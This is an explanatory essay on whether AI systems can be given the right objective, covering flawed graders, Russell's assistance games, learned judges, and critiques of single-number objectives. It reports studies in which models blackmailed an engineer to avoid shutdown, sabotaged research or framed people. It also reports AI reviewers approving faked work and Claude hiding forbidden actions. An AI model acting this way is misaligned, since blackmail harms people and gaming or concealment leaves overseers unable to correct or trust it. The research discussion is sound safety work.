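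Suppose a model is right about 30% of the time on some type of question, and the grader accepts every right answer but also 80% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 86% of the model's answers, so the average reward is 0.86 for answering and 0.5 for admitting ignorance. With an accurate answer key, the average reward for answering would be only 0.30. Training on this grader therefore pushes the model to answer where it should abstain, while training on the accurate key would push it to abstain. Because the researchers introduced the grader's errors themselves, they can check whether the model's behaviour after training follows those errors or the correct answers.

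## Can a better criterion make a system pursue what people want?

Developers can correct the mistakes they find in a grader, but nobody can list in advance everything people want. Some researchers therefore want systems to treat people's wishes as unknown, or to learn them from examples and reasons instead of a formula. Critics reply that some conflicts between values have no correct answer for a system to learn.

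### Machines that are unsure of the objective

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This may be reasonable for board games, whose rules define winning. In the real world, Russell argues, people have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly. Russell compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. A highly capable machine with a flawed objective could cause a catastrophe, and might act in advance to stop people from interfering.

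Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it observes what people choose, request, forbid or leave alone. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward function but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has to learn how bad a mistake is, whereas an open rubric states the penalty.

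Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on a desk and estimates a 20% chance that the owner still needs them. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −30 if the owner needs them. Asking first subtracts 1 because it interrupts the owner, who always answers correctly.

| Option | Papers are rubbish (80%) | Owner needs them (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away | 10 | −30 | 2 |
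| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 7 |

A robot that had to decide alone would throw the papers away, since 2 is more than 0. Asking is much better because the owner can stop the one action that would do harm. If $U$ is the unknown value of an action and $c$ the cost of asking, the robot should ask when

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - c \;>\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Leaving aside the trouble it takes, asking can never have a lower expected value than deciding alone. Russell cites a result about off switches that rests on similar reasoning. A robot that is unsure of a person's preferences does not expect to lose by letting the person switch it off, because a sensible person will do so only when the robot's plan is bad.

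The robot would not have to ask about everything. In this example, asking is best only if the chance that the owner needs the papers is between about 3% and 90%. Below that range, the interruption isn't worth it, and above it the robot should leave the papers alone.

Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only while it can still learn something. If nobody could ever answer, the robot might as well use the average value of 2 as a fixed objective. Russell therefore thinks the main difference from the standard model is that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

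### What people's behaviour reveals

The argument for asking depends on what the robot believes. If it believes that the owner answers wrongly 40% of the time, the expected value of asking first and following the answer falls from 7 to 1.4, so the robot does better to throw the papers away without asking. It will also skip asking if it starts out 99% sure, wrongly, that the papers are rubbish. Russell notes that the proof that such robots don't leave people worse off needs assumptions about the robots' starting probabilities. If a robot gives people's true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will correct it.

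Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine built on the assumption that people are perfectly rational might infer that the player wanted to lose. Schmer-Galunder takes a harder case from Clifford Geertz, an anthropologist who studied cockfights in Bali. Men there would bet large sums at even odds on a bird that was visibly outmatched. The bets displayed loyalty and saved face, but an observer who looked only at the money would call them irrational.

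To learn from behaviour like this, a machine needs a model of how people's actions reflect what they want. Somebody has to choose or train that model, so the risk of specifying the wrong objective remains. Russell lists other open problems. A machine that serves many people has to weigh their interests against one another. Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve a person's present wishes or those the person will have in ten years. The machine might also influence people to want things that are easier to provide, much as a forecaster can gain accuracy by steering the outcome.

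Russell supports the proposal with theorems about idealised robots that keep explicit probabilities over possible reward functions. Developers don't build such probabilities into language models. Russell expected AI to move back towards systems built from well-defined parts over the following decade, but today's leading models are still large neural networks. A developer could reward a language model for asking questions at the right moments. The model might then learn to pursue what its user wants, or it might just learn to ask questions when graders like to see them.

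### Learned judgement instead of written rules

LaCroix and Bengio think moral norms resemble other kinds of knowledge that people use easily but can't put into words. They argue that the success of deep learning shows that implicit specifications capture such knowledge better than explicit rules do.

In one of their examples, a journalist had Google's software translate the opening of a Hemingway story from Japanese back into English. The older software produced a nonsensical sentence about a leopard. After Google switched to deep learning, the result was almost as good as a human translation, apart from a missing article. This is weaker support for their claim than it seems, because the older software was also statistical and had learned from data. The comparison therefore doesn't test learning against hand-written rules.

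Their mathematical argument, that writing out a deep network takes a huge number of linear rules, has a similar weakness. A network that approximates the square of a number may also consist of many linear pieces, but "multiply the number by itself" is one short rule. So a large number of linear pieces doesn't prove that no compact rule exists, although nobody has found one for morality.

A more practical objection is that a learned judge is itself a proxy. Its verdicts depend on who supplied its training examples, and a system trained to satisfy it can exploit its mistakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI reviewers that accepted write-ups of work other AI systems had not really done, occasionally even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress. These are informal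 observations from using the systems, but they are consistent with the experiments on flawed graders.

Developers can combine written principles with learned judgement. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. The document includes words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which no program could check directly, so its effect depends on how a model interprets them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as the document describes.

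### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. They began with a failure that Anthropic had found in its own and other companies' models. In one fictional scenario, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials.

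Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations, but in these scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers suspect it fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

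They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on various sets of examples and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when this would help it reach its goal.

| Examples used in the extra training | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
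| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second and third rows shows the model behaving well, so good actions alone cannot explain the difference. To get the richer responses, the researchers added instructions while the model wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about its role, but also to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of giving reasons from the benefit of these particular attitudes.

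The advice examples were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer to each user, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

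The study also used a learned judge that was a poor proxy. For the second row, a language model checked that each response avoided the unethical option. The results were worse when the researchers instead selected responses with a preference model, a network that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people prefer. They think this model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

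Models that did well on the tests did not always behave better elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve results in a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train directly on cases like the test, because a problem may remain nearly as common while developers lose their ability to detect it.

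In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behaved admirably. This combined training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless. But models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. They had apparently learned to describe Claude's character without fully adopting it.

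### How far good behaviour carries over

OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

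On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most conversational tests, the first two scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the documents about misbehaving AI led to better results than those about well-behaved AI. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

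The two companies' results are hard to compare because Anthropic's documents explained a particular set of values at length, while OpenAI's described fictional choices. Anthropic also checked whether the benefits survived training aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI used only training on unrelated skills. OpenAI's approach is closer to the hard case, in which long training for capability might gradually weaken what a model learned earlier.

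The more recent *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is encouraging but leaves that case open. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversational audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

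By December 2026 Anthropic's own assessment was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, had been investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. The update suggests that a good score on a few unfamiliar tests is a weak guarantee of good behaviour in general, though it doesn't contradict the May results, which showed that some training carries over much further than other training.

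Even the best of these methods leaves the reward in place. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that teaching a model reasons would prevent reward hacking if later training rewarded it, and they say developers still need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

### The case against a single number

All these proposals assume a system has something definite to learn. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue that no single number can represent what matters to a whole society, though they accept that one may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. People disagree about fairness, for example, because some want the same rules for everybody and others want similar results, and the two usually conflict.

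They also give a mathematical example of how adding things up can have strange effects. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities once each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and gets readings of 2, 1 and 2. The natural estimates are the readings themselves. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, for three or more quantities, another formula has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are:

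$$\hat{\mu}_i = \left(1 - \frac{n-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right) x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th reading and $n$ is the number of quantities. The formula shrinks the first estimate from 2 to 1.78. If the third reading had been 4, the first estimate would have been 1.90, even though the two quantities are unrelated. This is sensible if only the total error matters, but the formula may make the estimate worse for somebody who needs just one of the quantities.

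*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) raises a deeper problem, based on an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a diner has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. The diner thinks whipped cream improves the pie, so if the two desserts were exactly equal, adding cream would make the pie the better choice. Yet the diner may still not find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. Chang concludes that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

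No scoring function $u$ can represent this. Since neither dessert is better, their scores would have to be equal, and then

$$u(\text{pie with cream}) > u(\text{pie}) = u(\text{sorbet})$$

which contradicts the diner's judgement. Goodman uses this against Russell's plan to learn a reward function from people's choices. A diner who picks the pie has not revealed that it is at least as good as the sorbet. One could reply that the diner is merely unsure, but Chang's example is meant to exclude that, because the diner has tasted both and is the authority on what tastes good to them.

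### Several objectives, and limits on all of them

A system can avoid some of these problems by keeping several scores instead of one. Suppose the pie scores 8 for richness and 3 for freshness, and the sorbet scores 3 and 8. Cream raises the pie's richness to 9. The pie with cream beats the plain pie, but neither version beats the sorbet on both scores, which is what the diner reported.

Such a system can discard any option that another option beats on one score and at least equals on the rest. The remaining options are called Pareto optimal, and there may be many of them. In the clinic with 10 hours of staff time, every split between appointments and follow-up that leaves no time idle is Pareto optimal, including the one with no follow-up. Kloumann and Tygert point out that choosing among such options is the question of fairness that people wanted to settle.

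Kloumann and Tygert prefer prohibitions, backed by a quick response when something goes wrong, as in a legal system. They think firm boundaries can be more robust than a search for the best outcome when people disagree or try to cheat. With prohibitions, people also don't have to assign a value to everything. But an optimiser tends to go right up to a boundary, so much of the result depends on where the boundary is set.

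Every such choice implies a trade-off. Under the two-hour minimum for follow-up, the clinic spends 8 hours on appointments and 2 on follow-up. It would make the same choice by maximising $\sqrt{x} + w\sqrt{y}$, where $x$ is the hours of appointments, $y$ the hours of follow-up, and

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{y}{x}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{8}} = 0.5$$

The rule therefore in effect gives follow-up half the weight of appointments, though nobody wrote that weight down. People who refuse to use numbers also make trade-offs. The American radiologists' diagnoses implied a ratio between the two kinds of error, whether or not the radiologists had ever thought of one.

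This reply has limits, because a weight calculated from one decision may fail to predict the next. If the clinic had 20 hours of staff time, the same two-hour rule would lead to 18 hours of appointments, and the implied weight would fall to about 0.33. Kloumann and Tygert add that any behaviour maximises a function that is 1 for whatever happens and 0 for everything else, but nobody could use such a function to make a decision. Every choice implies some trade-off, but that doesn't show that people have a stable set of weights for a machine to discover.

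### Who sets the weights

If the weights are not there to be discovered, somebody has to choose them. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that this makes optimisation political whenever people disagree about the goal or how to reach it. Rehak gives three examples. A factory that uses AI to predict machine failures has an uncontroversial goal and method. A school that uses AI to improve learning has a goal most people share, but tracking pupils' behaviour and friendships would be contentious. A government that wants AI to make "better" decisions has not yet defined what "better" means.

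In the last case, Rehak considers it circular to hope that AI will provide an answer above politics, because people must agree on an objective before a system can optimise it. This is too strong if it means that they must agree completely first. A solver can calculate the results of several rival objectives, and people may change their minds when they see them. They can also revise the weights later, which is easier if developers apply the weights after training instead of during it, as in the X-ray experiments. Rehak accepts that AI can calculate such scenarios.

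Rehak imagines an AI system that recommends closing a city to cars. Residents would immediately argue about how its designers had weighed cyclists' safety against drivers' convenience, just as they would if a politician had proposed the plan. Publishing the weights would at least show residents what to argue about, but the city council would still have to vote.
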